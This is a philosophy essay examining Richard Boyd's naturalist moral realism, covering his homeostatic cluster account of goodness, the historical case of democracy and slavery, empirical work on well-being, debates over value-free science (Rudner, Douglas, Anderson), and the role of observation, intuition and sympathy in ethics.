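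In *Natural Kindness* (2015), Matthew Slater accepts that many scientific kinds are clusters of properties, but denies that homeostatic mechanisms are necessary or sufficient for such a kind. Every electron has the same mass, charge and spin, for instance, and physicists can rely on this without knowing of a mechanism that holds these properties together. Slater's point matters less for Boyd's definition of goodness than for the advice Boyd draws from that definition. If human goods merely happened to occur together, we would have no reason to expect that promoting one would help secure the others.

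### Homeostatic consequentialism

Consequentialists judge actions and policies by what they bring about. Boyd's version has four parts:

1. There are a number of important human goods, which satisfy human needs. Some of the needs are physical. Others are psychological or social, and probably include love and friendship, working with others, control over one's own life, art and intellectual activity, and recreation. Which needs people have is an empirical question.
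2. In a wide variety of circumstances these goods cluster. In moderation they support one another, and certain mechanisms help to hold them together, probably including mutual respect, political democracy, egalitarian social relations, good manners, and access to education and information.
3. Moral goodness is this cluster together with the mechanisms that unify it. Actions, policies and traits of character are good to the extent that they tend to bring about the goods or to strengthen the mechanisms.
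4. People who care about goodness can use it as a guide to action, because the goods conflict less than they otherwise would, and because keeping them in balance is itself part of what is good.

Boyd compares moral practice to designing cars. Buyers want a car that is economical, fast, comfortable and durable. A much bigger engine would make it faster, but it would burn more fuel and add weight that spoils the handling. A good designer develops each quality only as far as the others allow. A good engineer also relaxes these limits through inventions such as fuel injection, which got more power out of the same petrol. Similarly, a couple with a baby may have to choose between earning enough and having enough time with the child. They can divide the work sensibly, but a nursery at the workplace would let them have more of both.

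The comparison also raises a doubt, because a racing driver and a taxi firm want different cars and neither is mistaken. If people may likewise weigh human goods differently, there seems to be no single balance for morality to aim at. Boyd answers that when goods go together, weighing them differently has little effect on the verdict. Suppose a town is choosing between two housing policies and scores each out of ten for its effects on health and on independence. If one policy scores 8 and 7 and the other 5 and 4, everyone who values both goods will prefer the higher-scoring one. If one scores 8 for health and 3 for independence, while the other scores 4 and 7, people who give health more than half the weight will disagree with people who give it less. Boyd thinks that most real choices are like the first case, and that this is why the major moral theories agree about most of them.

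The theory was built to meet the five conditions. People can recognise many of their own and one another's needs, so they started with some true beliefs. Needs can be observed in ordinary ways. The cluster must have a natural definition because nobody yet knows exactly what is in it. People everywhere discuss benefit and harm when they discuss what is good, so the cluster has some influence on how they use the word "good". And a cluster has borderline cases, so we should expect some moral questions to have no answer.

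Adams (2003) thinks that finite things are good by resembling God, yet in *Anti-Consequentialism and the Transcendence of the Good* he calls Boyd's view "the most plausible and promising version of naturalist moral realism."

Others doubt that goodness is a cluster at all. Michael Rubin argued against the idea in "Is Goodness a Homeostatic Property Cluster?" (*Ethics*, 2008). Boyd himself reports a difficulty raised by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. The properties that make an animal a blackbird all seem to belong to the animal, whereas health belongs to individuals, friendship to pairs of people and democracy to whole societies. Boyd replies that species are like this too, since interbreeding is a property of populations.

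Actions raise a related problem. A healthy animal has the properties that make up health. But if a stranger returns a lost wallet, her action is good without having friendship, leisure or any of the other goods in the cluster. Boyd's third clause allows for this by counting an action as good when it tends to promote the cluster. "Good" then works like "healthy", which people use both of a person and of the food that keeps the person well. This is a natural enough way to talk, but it means Boyd's comparison with species fits good lives and good societies better than good deeds.

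### Democracy and slavery

Boyd gives his main example of moral discovery in only two sentences. He says people would not have understood how democracy helps to hold human goods together if conditions had not allowed the first limited democracies to develop. He adds that they could see "the depth of the moral peculiarity of slavery" only with the insights from those experiments.

He is right that the early democracies were limited. Athens was a democracy from about 508 BC, but women and slaves had no part in its government. In the United States, the census of 1790 counted about 700,000 slaves in a population of 3.9 million. Democracy and slavery may even have supported each other. Early in the sixth century BC, Athens stopped enslaving its own citizens for debt, and its landowners came to rely more on slaves from abroad. The historian M. I. Finley described one side of Greek history as "the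 advance, hand in hand, of freedom and slavery".

People were slow to learn that democracy promotes other goods, and for a long time many concluded the opposite. Plato, who had seen the Athenian democracy put Socrates to death, thought it one of the worst forms of government. James Madison wrote in 1788 that even if every Athenian citizen had been a Socrates, the assembly would still have been a mob. Good evidence for Boyd's claim is recent. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues followed countries from 1960 to 2010 and estimated that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20 per cent in the long run, apparently because democracies invest more in capital, schooling and health. Nobody knew this when Parliament or Congress voted to abolish slavery. People could at least learn from the early democracies that farmers and craftsmen could sit on juries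 and hold office competently, and that they cared about being able to.

Democracy may still have made slavery harder to defend. Chonabayashi suggests that people who know that taking part in politics matters to human well-being can see what is wrong with an institution that shuts some people out of it. This account is thin, because slaves suffered worse wrongs than being denied the vote. A better version would be that democracy undermined one excuse for slavery. Masters said that slaves were incapable of running their own lives, but kings and nobles had said much the same about the ancestors of the men who were now voting.

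Some of the evidence fits Boyd's account. In 1777, Prince Hall and other black men in Massachusetts petitioned the legislature to free the state's slaves, arguing that every principle behind the American quarrel with Britain supported their case. The preamble to Pennsylvania's 1780 law for gradual abolition gave thanks for deliverance from British tyranny and described a duty to extend some of that freedom to others. But these were arguments from consistency, made before anyone had much experience of what American democracy would do for health, education or friendship. They suggest that Americans applied a principle they already held, rather than first discovering how democracy supports other goods and then reconsidering slavery.

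Other evidence fits Boyd's account badly. Aristotle reports that some people in his day thought slavery unjust because it rested on force, yet historians know of no movement to abolish it in Athens. The United States had nearly four million slaves by 1860. As American states gave the vote to poorer white men, several took it from black men who already had it, as New Jersey did in 1807 and Pennsylvania in 1838. In 1858 James Henry Hammond, a senator from South Carolina, told the Senate that every society needs a class to do its menial work.

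People also did not need democracy to condemn slavery. Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in the fourth-century Roman Empire, condemned slave-owning outright. A small group of Quakers and Mennonites in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested against slavery in 1688. Parliament voted to abolish it in most of the British Empire in 1833, when most British men could not vote. Boyd's phrase about seeing the "depth" of the wrong leaves room for earlier critics, but his word "only" is too strong. At most, the history supports the claim that democracy gave opponents of slavery a useful argument, which many democrats long ignored.

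It also matters who was learning. Slaves knew that slavery was terrible without an experiment in democracy, and they ran away and rebelled under every kind of government. Objecting to one's own enslavement is not quite the same as objecting to slavery, since some freed slaves in Rome and the French Caribbean went on to own slaves. But slaves had the best evidence about slavery, and the free people who made the laws mostly did not ask them for it.

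Chonabayashi objects that Boyd's example does not show the kind of theory-dependence that Boyd finds in science. When physicists revised the theory of heat, they also changed the standard by which they judged thermometers. In Boyd's example, people revise a belief about democracy and then a belief about slavery, but he describes no change in how they find things out. The antislavery movement may supply such a change. Courts in the southern states generally did not let black people testify against whites. Abolitionists published the accounts of former slaves, among them Frederick Douglass's *Narrative* of 1845, and treated them as some of the best evidence available. If the belief that every adult is fit to have a say leads people to listen to witnesses they used to ignore, and those witnesses then correct their other beliefs, the cycle is much more like the one in physics. Boyd does not make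 this argument, but it strengthens his example considerably.

Chonabayashi also objects that any reliability here belongs to the social sciences. If psychologists and economists find out what people need and how to provide it, a moral theory seems to add nothing to their results. Boyd could answer by comparing morality to health. Physiologists, bacteriologists and nutritionists make the discoveries about health, but they still use the idea of health to see which results belong together and what they are for. That reply depends on human goods really belonging together, which Boyd mostly takes for granted.

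### Do human goods support one another?

Michael Bishop, an American philosopher, has done the most detailed work on this question in Boyd's tradition. In *The Network Theory of Well-Being* (2012), he describes a woman called Felicity, who has a happy relationship, close friends, a sport she enjoys and a successful career. Her success makes her more confident and optimistic, which in turn helps her succeed. Her friends' support makes her more trusting and generous, and so a better friend. Bishop calls this a positive causal network, and holds that people's well-being depends on the strength of their networks, or fragments of networks. A network is stronger if it can last longer and survive in a wider range of circumstances.

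Bishop draws on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who argues that good moods lead people to think and act in more varied ways, which helps them build friendships, skills and other resources that outlast the mood. These resources plausibly make people happier in turn, which would create a cycle. Bishop also notes that too much of one good can weaken a network. For example, very optimistic old people seem more likely to become depressed when something terrible happens. This agrees with Boyd's proviso that the goods support one another in moderation.

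Bishop uses Boyd's term "homeostatic property cluster" to define a positive causal network. In a blog post, *Feelin' Groovy*, he says that the second note to Boyd's essay sketches something much like the network theory. The note raises the idea only in passing, when Boyd says he is inclined to think individual well-being is a cluster. Boyd's main point there is that the cluster which defines moral goodness is a social one, in which meeting one person's needs tends to help meet other people's.

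The difference matters because a slave-owner could have had an excellent positive causal network. His wealth could have given him leisure, which helped him make friends, whose influence protected his wealth. Evidence that goods reinforce one another within a life is therefore not enough for Boyd, who needs evidence that they do so across a society.

In *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), Louis Tay and Ed Diener used Gallup's surveys of 60,865 people in 123 countries, who answered questions about six needs: food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. People whose needs were met reported better lives. They also rated their lives more highly if they lived in countries where other people's needs were met, even after Tay and Diener allowed for how well their own were met. Each need contributed to well-being largely regardless of whether the others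 were met. This isn't evidence against Boyd's claim that needs cluster, because he means that meeting one need makes it easier to meet the others, not that a met need is worth more when the others are met.

Surveys like this one can show that factors go together, but not why. As a reader pointed out in a comment on *A Fine Mess*, another of Bishop's posts, much research on well-being measures how factors go together without assuming anything about feedback. Respect and friendship might go together because respected people make friends more easily, because friends respect one another, or because cheerful people answer both questions more positively.

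Dennis Egger and colleagues provided better evidence with an experiment, reported in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022). They gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya, in villages chosen at random from a group of 653. The recipients spent more, and so did households that had received nothing, because much of the money went to local shops and workers. Prices hardly rose. The researchers estimated that each dollar given increased the local economy by about $2.50. Here, meeting some people's needs helped to meet other people's, though the experiment provides much more evidence about income than about friendship or art.

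Other goods seem to conflict. Shigehiro Oishi and Diener compared 132 countries in 2014 and found that people in rich countries were more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to say their lives had meaning, partly because they were more religious. The Global Flourishing Study, which has surveyed more than 200,000 people in 22 countries, reported a similar tension in 2025. If wealth tends to weaken religion and community, some mechanisms that spread material goods may undermine others that Boyd would want to keep.

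On the whole, findings of this kind give moderate support to Boyd's premise that human goods cluster. They don't test the rest of his theory. Someone could accept all of these results and still deny that moral goodness is this cluster, for instance because she thinks it is wrong to break a promise even when breaking it would serve the cluster better.

### What would refute the theory

Boyd thinks the discovery most likely to prove him wrong would be that there are two or more stable ways of balancing human goods, each of which sacrifices some goods to a degree we would find unacceptable. For example, one society might bring people up to live among their relations, so that hardly anyone is lonely but few choose their work or whom to marry. Another might give people those choices but leave many of them lonely. The conflict would have to come from fixed features of human nature, so that no future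 change in politics, the economy or morals could combine the advantages of both.

Each society would also shape its members to suit it. Children who grew up among their relations would come to need company more and independence less, so their belief that belonging matters most would be true partly because their community held it. Many of our hardest moral disagreements would then arise because people were attached to different arrangements, or were trying to combine the best of both, which would be impossible. To settle them, we would have to recognise that the word "good" had been referring to two things. Boyd compares this with the philosopher Hartry Field's account of the word "mass", which Field said referred partly to each of two quantities that Newton's followers had not yet learned to distinguish.

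Boyd concedes that this would refute moral realism in its ordinary sense. He argues that constructivism would not follow, because the beliefs would affect the truth only through ordinary causes. If parents believe their children can learn to read, they will build schools, and the children will probably learn. The belief helps make itself true, but it will be false if the schools are bad, whatever the parents think. Similarly, members of either society could be wrong about what their own arrangement required.

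Brogaard and Slote (2022), in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*, argue that Cornell realists cannot keep truth and belief apart in this way, and that their position is therefore inconsistent. Most of their argument concerns David Brink. Brink holds, roughly, that the word "right" refers to whatever property would guide our use of it if our beliefs were in an ideal form of reflective equilibrium. Brogaard and Slote infer that, for Brink, an action is right if and only if we would believe it to be right in that ideal state. Moral truth would then be what people would believe under ideal conditions, which is a standard form of anti-realism. Even if this argument succeeds against Brink, it does not apply to Boyd's theory of goodness, because he identifies goodness with the cluster, and people could bring all their beliefs into perfect agreement and still be wrong about what they need.

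They also argue that moral explanations rely on words such as "person", and that who counts as a person in the moral sense depends on a culture's convictions. This objection bears more directly on Boyd's view, because his cluster concerns the needs of "people generally", and a slave-owner might have denied that his slaves were people in the relevant sense. Boyd can reply that he means human beings, and that slaves were hungry and missed their children whether or not their masters thought it mattered. But then it is part of his definition that every human being's needs count, which the evidence for clustering does not establish. If a society could mistreat a small group without any effect on the rest, the facts about mutual support would not explain why the mistreatment was wrong.

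The scenario that would refute Boyd would be very hard to confirm, because it concerns every arrangement that people might ever try. Many philosophers have thought that goods conflict permanently. Isaiah Berlin, for example, held that liberty and equality cannot both be had in full. Boyd can accept that, just as we accept that no car can be best in every respect. To refute him, a pessimist would need something like Carnot's proof that no heat engine can exceed a certain efficiency. She would have to show, from what human beings are like, that no upbringing or institution could give people both close families and the freedom to choose how they live. Until someone does, Boyd can answer any example of conflict by saying that nobody has yet invented the arrangement that would ease it.

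## Is science free of values?

Someone could accept everything Boyd says about human needs and still think that inquiry into them changes its character once it becomes ethics. Scientists, on this view, keep their values out of their work, while moral reasoners have little else to work with. This is the first half of the standard objection, and people who call science "value-neutral" can mean at least three different things by it. Take the finding that lead from petrol lowered children's intelligence. Someone who calls it value-neutral may mean that:

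1. The researchers asserted no moral conclusion. They reported that lead harms children's brains, and not that governments ought to ban leaded petrol.
2. Moral and political values did not influence the researchers' choices, such as what to study, which children to compare and how much evidence to ask for.
3. The finding does not depend on such values for its truth. Lead harms the brain whether or not anyone cares about children.

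Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A chemist might study lead because he hopes to clear his employer's product, find that it is harmful, and publish the result without recommending anything. His values would have influenced his choices, but he would have drawn no moral conclusion and the result would still be true.

The value-free ideal is the view that moral and political values should play no part when scientists decide what the evidence shows. Even its defenders accept that scientists' interests influence what they study, and that morality limits what they may do to their human and animal subjects.

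### Relying on theories and relying on values

Boyd's argument requires scientific method to depend on theories that scientists already accept, because he finds the same dependence in moral reasoning. It does not require the method to depend on moral values. An archaeologist who dates a hearth by radiocarbon relies on physicists' theory of carbon-14 decay, whatever she thinks about war or property. On Boyd's account, her method works because that theory is approximately true, and this would be so even if no moral value had ever influenced a scientist.

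Boyd says that class interests, not the facts, have determined much of what psychologists have written about intelligence. But he treats this as distortion, and argues that the distortion works only because the psychologists' words refer to something real. Racists could use the claim that black people lacked intelligence to justify keeping them in the worst jobs only because people already knew from other contexts that intelligence was a real trait.

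People confuse the two kinds of dependence partly because the arguments for both start from the same premise. Observations alone never settle which theory is true, so scientists also need background assumptions. Anderson (2004) explains in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* that feminist philosophers inferred from this that scientists may choose some of these assumptions because they fit their political values. Boyd starts from the same premise, but in his account the assumptions come from accepted theories.

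An assumption can also be both a theory and the product of a value. Biologists long described the sperm as active and the egg as passive. This theory guided what they looked for, but it also owed much to ideas about men and women. In *Values in Science*, Douglas mentions accounts of fertilisation among the cases in which such presuppositions kept scientists from seeing other explanations.

The word "values" is also ambiguous. In 1977 Kuhn used it for qualities scientists want in a theory, such as accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. A physicist who prefers the simpler of two equations is making a value judgement in Kuhn's sense, but this doesn't show that physics depends on morals.

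### Rudner on how sure a scientist must be

The best-known argument that moral values enter science comes from the American philosopher Richard Rudner. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Rudner thought the usual arguments for this conclusion were weak. People must value science to do it, and they must choose which problems to work on, but an opponent can say that they make these choices before the scientific work begins.

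Rudner's own argument is that scientific work itself requires moral judgments. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses. No hypothesis is ever completely verified, so she must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how morally bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poisonous ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

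Rudner gives no numbers for the two cases, but we can supply some. Suppose that releasing a lethal batch of the drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a safe one. Let q be the probability, given the tests so far, that the batch is lethal. The expected harm is 999q if we release the batch and 1 − q if we throw it away, so releasing it is better only if 999q is less than 1 − q, that is, if q is below 1 in 1,000. If shipping a bad batch of buckles is only four times as bad as scrapping a good one, the threshold is 1 in 5. So if the tests leave a 2 per cent chance that each batch is bad, the factory should ship the buckles and hold back the drug, although the evidence is equally strong in both cases.

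Statisticians more often base the threshold on how often a test would let a bad batch through. Rudner quotes a textbook that lists three levels in common use, 5 per cent, 1 per cent and 0.3 per cent, and concedes that there is "nothing sacred" about them. Suppose a chemist wants to catch any batch in which at least 1 per cent of the vials are contaminated, and passes a batch only if every vial she tests is clean. If exactly 1 per cent of a large batch is contaminated, the chance that n vials in a row are clean is about 0.99ⁿ. To bring this below 5 per cent she must test 299 vials, below 1 per cent 459, and below 0.3 per cent 579. A stricter level leaves her fewer vials to sell, because she can't sell those she has opened, and the calculation doesn't determine which level she should choose.

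The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. The chemist can report that the probability is 2 per cent and let someone else decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this, and answered that reporting a probability of 2 per cent means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 2 per cent, which requires another judgement about whether the evidence is good enough. His answer is too quick, because someone can be fairly confident that it will rain without accepting any hypothesis about probabilities.

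However, a scientist who advises others has to put her confidence into words. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for advisers, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for instance, uses "likely" for probabilities of at least 66 per cent. A scientist whose estimate runs from 60 to 70 per cent has to decide whether to use the word, knowing that governments may act on it.

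Isaac Levi argued in 1960 that scientists should apply the same standards of inference whatever the practical consequences. But standards vary between fields. Particle physicists usually announce a discovery only if chance alone would produce such a result less than one time in a million, while researchers in many other fields accept a chance of about one in twenty. Douglas explains that waiting to accept a new particle does little harm, whereas accepting it too soon could waste effort and embarrass physicists. These are hardly moral matters, so Rudner's argument works best for research that people will act on.

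It also does not change the facts, since the chemist's threshold has no effect on whether the vials contain poison. Rudner did not conclude that science is subjective. He thought that scientists who make these value judgements without noticing leave part of their method uncontrolled, and that to become more objective they would eventually need a "science of ethics". He expected that even a proper start on this would take generations. So he argued from the role of values in science that people should study values scientifically, which the standard objection implies they cannot do.

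### Douglas on where values belong

Heather Douglas, the philosopher who did most to revive Rudner's argument, extends it to the recording of data. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* she describes a study, completed in 1978, in which researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years, and a fourth group none. They then examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other teams examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Maine weakened its water-quality standards based on one of these reviews, which industry had sponsored.

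A pathologist who is unsure whether a slide shows cancer still has to classify it. If she counts too many doubtful slides as healthy, the government may regulate dioxin too weakly. If she counts too many as cancerous, it may impose unnecessary costs on industry. Douglas concludes that the pathologist has to consider which error is worse, and so has to weigh public health against economic cost.

Douglas argues against leaving such questions to an ethics committee, because outsiders often wouldn't know which errors were possible. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists realised that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe worked out that the chance was negligible. Few people outside Los Alamos could have thought of the danger or ruled it out.

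Douglas distinguishes two roles for values, to stop them from corrupting science. A value plays a direct role when it is a reason for a choice, as when a researcher refuses an experiment because it would be cruel. It plays an indirect role when it only affects how much evidence a researcher requires. She allows direct roles in choosing projects and methods, but only indirect ones in interpreting evidence. Out of concern for public health, the pathologist may demand stronger evidence before calling a slide healthy, but she may not call it cancerous because she wants tighter regulation.

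Kevin Elliott objects in *Douglas on values* (2013) that this distinction is ambiguous. It might concern the logical role a value plays in someone's reasoning, or whether the scientist intends the consequences she is weighing. Douglas answers that she means the first. But scientists may not know which role their values play, so she suggests watching how they respond to new evidence. If a toxicologist never changes his mind however much evidence comes in, either he is treating his values as evidence or he fears one kind of error so much that nobody else should rely on him. The advice is sensible, but in giving it Douglas concedes that a value can stay in its permitted role and still keep a scientist from ever accepting an unwelcome result.

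### The case for keeping values out

That concession helps people who defend the value-free ideal. Sikorski (2024) argues that anyone who lets moral and political values into scientific reasoning must also accept practices that most people think are corrupt, such as bias in favour of whoever pays for the research. Douglas's rule forbids a drug company's researchers to call a drug safe because they want to sell it. But if they sincerely think that keeping a good drug off the market is much worse than selling a slightly dangerous one, they could set a low standard of proof for safety without breaking the rule. To object, we would have to say that they have weighed the two errors wrongly, which is a moral judgement.

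Menon and Stegenga (2023), in *Sisyphean Science*, defend the ideal while granting, for the sake of argument, that science free of values may be impossible and even undesirable. They think scientists should still act as if it were the goal. Similarly, a family in debt might do well to aim at spending nothing on treats, even if reaching that goal would make them miserable. Karliuk (2025), in *What is the value free ideal*, would keep the ideal as a constraint on when scientists may appeal to values and which ones they may choose. Neither proposal would help the chemist with her vials, since she has to choose some threshold, but they might stop her from appealing to her values where the evidence already settles the matter.

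Most philosophers who work on the subject have rejected the ideal of value-free science and are now trying to say which influences of values are legitimate. In *The new demarcation problem*, Holman and Wilholt (2022) named this task after Karl Popper's problem of separating science from pseudoscience. Daniel Steel and Kyle Powys Whyte propose that moral and political values must never conflict with whatever promotes the discovery of truth. This rule is hard to apply in advance, because it may be clear only in hindsight what promoted the discovery of truth. Janet Kourany proposes instead that science should meet sound moral standards as well as standards of evidence. But then scientists would have to decide what to do when the evidence strongly supports a theory that their moral standards condemn.

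### Anderson on evidence for value judgements

Elizabeth Anderson, an American moral and political philosopher, asks why people expect values to corrupt science. She finds two arguments, which she thinks contradict each other. According to one, a feminist scientist will be tempted to ignore facts that are inconvenient for feminism. According to the other, no fact can count for or against a value judgement, because nobody can deduce what ought to be from what is. But if no fact could count against feminism, no fact would be inconvenient for it. Anderson grants that nobody can deduce a value judgement from the facts alone, but the same is true of scientific theories, and data still support those.

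Anderson thinks the danger is dogmatism, and that people can hold their values without it. Millions of committed communists in Eastern Europe changed their minds when they found out what life under communism was like. Anderson thinks emotions often provide this kind of evidence. She imagines Diane, who has always wanted to be a politician but finds the backbiting dispiriting and her victories hollow. If Diane's feelings merely reflected her earlier opinions, they could not have surprised her. Diane can also check her feelings against the facts. A friend might show her that a law she thought merely symbolic had changed the terms of the debate, in which case her disappointment would be a mistake.

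Anderson's main example is *Separating Together* (1997), a study of divorce by the psychologist Abigail Stewart and four colleagues. Researchers who idealise lifelong marriage tend to ask whether divorce harms people, and they compare divorced families with married ones to find out. Stewart's team thought that because families who divorce were usually in trouble already, this was like judging hospitals by comparing the health of people inside and outside them. As feminists, they also doubted that one kind of family suits everyone. So they asked how people's experiences of divorce differed and changed over time, and they treated divorce as an opportunity for growth as well as a loss.

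These values influenced what Stewart's team could find out but didn't determine the answers. The team recruited families from court records, whereas Judith Wallerstein, who had argued that divorce scars children for life, had studied people who came to a clinic, where those coping badly are more likely to turn up. Seventy per cent of the women in Stewart's study thought their personalities had improved since the divorce. Many were poorer than before but were pleased with their finances because they controlled the money themselves.

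The team also had an unwelcome result, that some children suffered from their fathers' regular visits. They looked further and found that this happened when the parents were still fighting and each visit led to another argument. They then decided that it would be unfair to examine only unwelcome results so closely, and rechecked a welcome one, that divorced mothers did better if they worked full-time. This was true of mothers who had worked before the divorce, but those who had stayed at home did worse if they took a job.

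Anderson concludes from this that the influence of values is illegitimate when it drives inquiry to "a predetermined conclusion", as it would if researchers chose a sample or an analysis that could give only one answer. By this test, Wallerstein was entitled to think of divorce as a loss, and her mistake was to study a biased sample.

The study's evidence bears on the researchers' dispute because, as Anderson points out, both sides were interested in the well-being of the families. The study does not show that evidence can settle every dispute about divorce. A man who believes that marriage vows bind people however unhappy they are could accept every figure in it and still oppose divorce. Boyd's evidence about human needs likewise bears on a moral dispute only when both sides care about meeting those needs.

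Anderson argues that experience can count against things people value for their own sake. One mother in the study believed in firm parental authority as part of a proper family. After the divorce she had no husband to share decisions with, and the arrangement no longer made sense to her, so she consulted her children more. Anderson takes this as evidence that firm authority was no longer good in itself for that family. A critic could say that the mother's preferences simply changed. Clough, in *Getting to the Point*, notes that Anderson's evidence for value judgements is this sort of informal experience, not scientific findings. To answer the critic, Anderson needs a way to distinguish between people who have learned from such experience and people who have merely got used to a new life.

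### Whom the argument helps

If values influence science, the standard objection is weaker, but this does not automatically help a moral realist. The doctoral thesis *Values in Ethics and Science* (1995) argues that facts are value-laden as part of a case against realism about both ethics and science. An anti-realist might reason that values are only attitudes, that they help decide which theories scientists accept, and that accepted theories therefore partly reflect attitudes. Boyd rejected this way of uniting ethics and science.

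Rudner's thresholds do little to support anti-realism. Two chemists who set different thresholds may disagree about a batch after testing 300 vials, but they will usually agree once they have tested enough. Values that influence which theories occur to scientists are more of a problem for Boyd, because they add to Stanford's worry about theories that nobody has thought of. More tests of the same kind would not have helped biologists who never considered that the egg might play an active part in fertilization. They eventually gave up the idea that the egg is passive, after finding that molecules on its surface bind the sperm, but this doesn't show that scientists always notice such mistakes.

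Anderson can give Boyd more help than Rudner or Douglas, who argue that scientists must make value judgements but don't show that evidence bears on whether those judgements are right. If she is correct, a mistaken value, like a mistaken theory, may mislead scientists for a time, but experience can correct it. Her example also contains something like Boyd's theory-method dialectic. The team's values led them to look for differences between people, and they adopted a better rule of method because they worried about treating welcome results too gently. The resemblance is incomplete, though, because they improved the rule by thinking about bias, not by discovering that a moral belief was wrong.

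Anderson also does not claim to have established moral realism. She says her argument does not presuppose any particular theory of what value judgements mean. A constructivist could agree that evidence bears on our values and add that it does so only because of standards we have adopted.

Some philosophers think that moral and scientific beliefs are justified in the same way. *Non-Foundationalism, Holism and Considered Moral Judgements*, a 1996 doctoral thesis, argues that anyone who gives up foundations and judges beliefs as a whole in other fields must accept reflective equilibrium in ethics. The philosopher Brian Leiter disagrees. In "Moral Facts and Best Explanations" (2001), he argues that we can explain people's moral beliefs without supposing that there are moral facts, and that these explanations are simpler and account for more. He also thinks that the standards of science deserve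 our trust because people who follow them can predict and control what happens.

Leiter could therefore accept that Rudner's chemist makes moral judgements and still see no reason to trust moral reasoning. If she says that a batch is safe and it is not, patients will fall ill however serious she thought a mistake would be. Boyd would have to show that moral reasoners can discover their mistakes in some comparable way, and the presence of values in science does not show that.

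## What counts as observation in ethics

If moral reasoning corrects itself, moral reasoners need some way of finding out that they are wrong, as Rudner's chemist does when patients fall ill. Boyd says that the data of ethics are observations. Many philosophers assume instead that moral intuitions, which are judgements people make about particular cases without explicit inference, do this job. On their view, people test a general principle by checking whether it gives the right verdict in particular cases, much as a physicist checks a theory against readings. Boyd thinks this comparison misplaces intuitions, since they mostly reflect people's upbringing.

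### What Boyd includes

Boyd argues that if goodness is a natural property, consisting of satisfied human needs and whatever keeps them satisfied, then people can observe it as they observe other facts about human beings. It would be odd if observation mattered in the study of every natural property except goodness.

The treatment of newborn babies is a good example of what Boyd has in mind, though he does not use it. Until the 1980s surgeons often operated on premature babies with little anaesthetic. Many doctors thought such young babies hardly felt pain, and they knew anaesthetics could kill them. They also gave the babies a drug that paralysed them, so nobody could see them flinch. In 1987 *The Lancet* published a trial by Kanwaljeet Anand and two colleagues on premature babies having an operation on a blood vessel near the heart. Some had the usual light anaesthetic, and others also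 had a strong painkiller. Those without the painkiller had a much larger surge of stress hormones and more complications afterwards. Doctors soon came to think it wrong to operate in the old way. They already believed they should not cause patients needless pain, and the measurements gave them reason to think they were doing so.

Boyd also counts less formal kinds of observation, which psychologists and historians already rely on. We observe ourselves, partly by introspection, for example when a man notices that he has been happier since he stopped drinking. We observe other people with trained judgement, for example when a midwife can see that a mother is frightened although she says she is fine. We also use sympathy to tell how other people are doing. Boyd accepts each of these only where it is generally reliable.

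All moral observations depend on what the observer already believes. A docter who thought that newborns felt no pain could watch one grimace and call it a reflex. Boyd thinks this dependence does no harm, in ethics or in science, if the beliefs are roughly right, so his defence of moral observation requires people to have started with good enough beliefs about human needs.

### Intuitions as trained judgement

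Boyd compares moral intuitions to trained hunches like those of Lenman's chemistry professor. Like perceptions, these hunches do not come from explicit reasoning, but they are reliable only if the theories that shaped them are roughly true. Experts can rarely say everything their hunches rest on, and they sometimes know something before anyone can put it into words.

A teacher of thirty years may sense that a joke will humiliate a particular pupil, and her feeling deserves weight because she has seen so many children laugh along and then go quiet. But the feeling comes from her understanding, so it is not an independent check on that understanding. The surgeons were also experts, and operating on babies with little anaesthetic seemed acceptable to them because their teachers had been wrong about babies. Asking more surgeons would not have exposed the mistake, since most of them had the same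 training.

Ravish and Sirola blur this difference when they suggest that Boyd's moral observations can be treated as "considered judgments", meaning moral judgments people make confidently, in good conditions and with nothing to gain. If the observations were considered judgments, we would again be checking moral beliefs only against other moral beliefs. Boyd's answer is distinctive because it allows observations of things such as hormone levels, which people can record without first settling a moral question.

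It also has a drawback, since moral philosophers rely heavily on judgements about imaginary cases. Gilbert Harman (1977) describes two in *Ethics and observation*, the first chapter of *The Nature of Morality*. In one, a doctor can save five accident victims only by letting a sixth, who is much worse hurt, die. In the other, a doctor can save five dying patients only by cutting up a healthy man who has come in for routine tests and giving them his organs. Most people think the first doctor should save the five and the second must not. They therefore reject the principle that we should always choose to have five people alive and one dead rather than one alive and five dead, and they do so without observing anything.

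Boyd could say that our horror at the second case draws on long experience of what happens when people cannot trust those with power over them. If doctors killed patients, others would soon stop coming to the hospital. But most people would still object if the doctor could keep the killing secret for ever, and nobody's experience supports that judgement in the same way. On Boyd's account, we should trust that judgement less, or allow that the question may have no definite answer. Anyone who is certain that the secret killing is wrong will count this against his account. Lenman observes that many philosophers would give intuition itself the controlling role that observation has in science. They then have to explain how intuition could play it.

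### Sympathy

Boyd uses "sympathy" to mean the capacity to imagine oneself in someone else's situation. People sometimes do this without meaning to when another person is doing very well or very badly. Sympathy helps us judge how well others are doing and how they would do if things changed. A woman who wonders whether to move her widowed father into a flat near her own may picture his days there, without his garden or the neighbour he plays cards with. Following the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, Boyd holds that sympathy also motivates us. Picturing her father's loneliness makes the woman unhappy, so she wants to prevent it.

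Many philosophers feel that a person who agrees that an act is wrong but does not care at all has failed to understand something. Boyd thinks they are nearly right, because such a person probably lacks sympathy, and so lacks the usual means of finding out what is good or bad for other people, a defect a little like colour-blindness. He presents this as a fact about human psychology with exceptions, since some con artists and sociopaths may use a theory to understand people instead.

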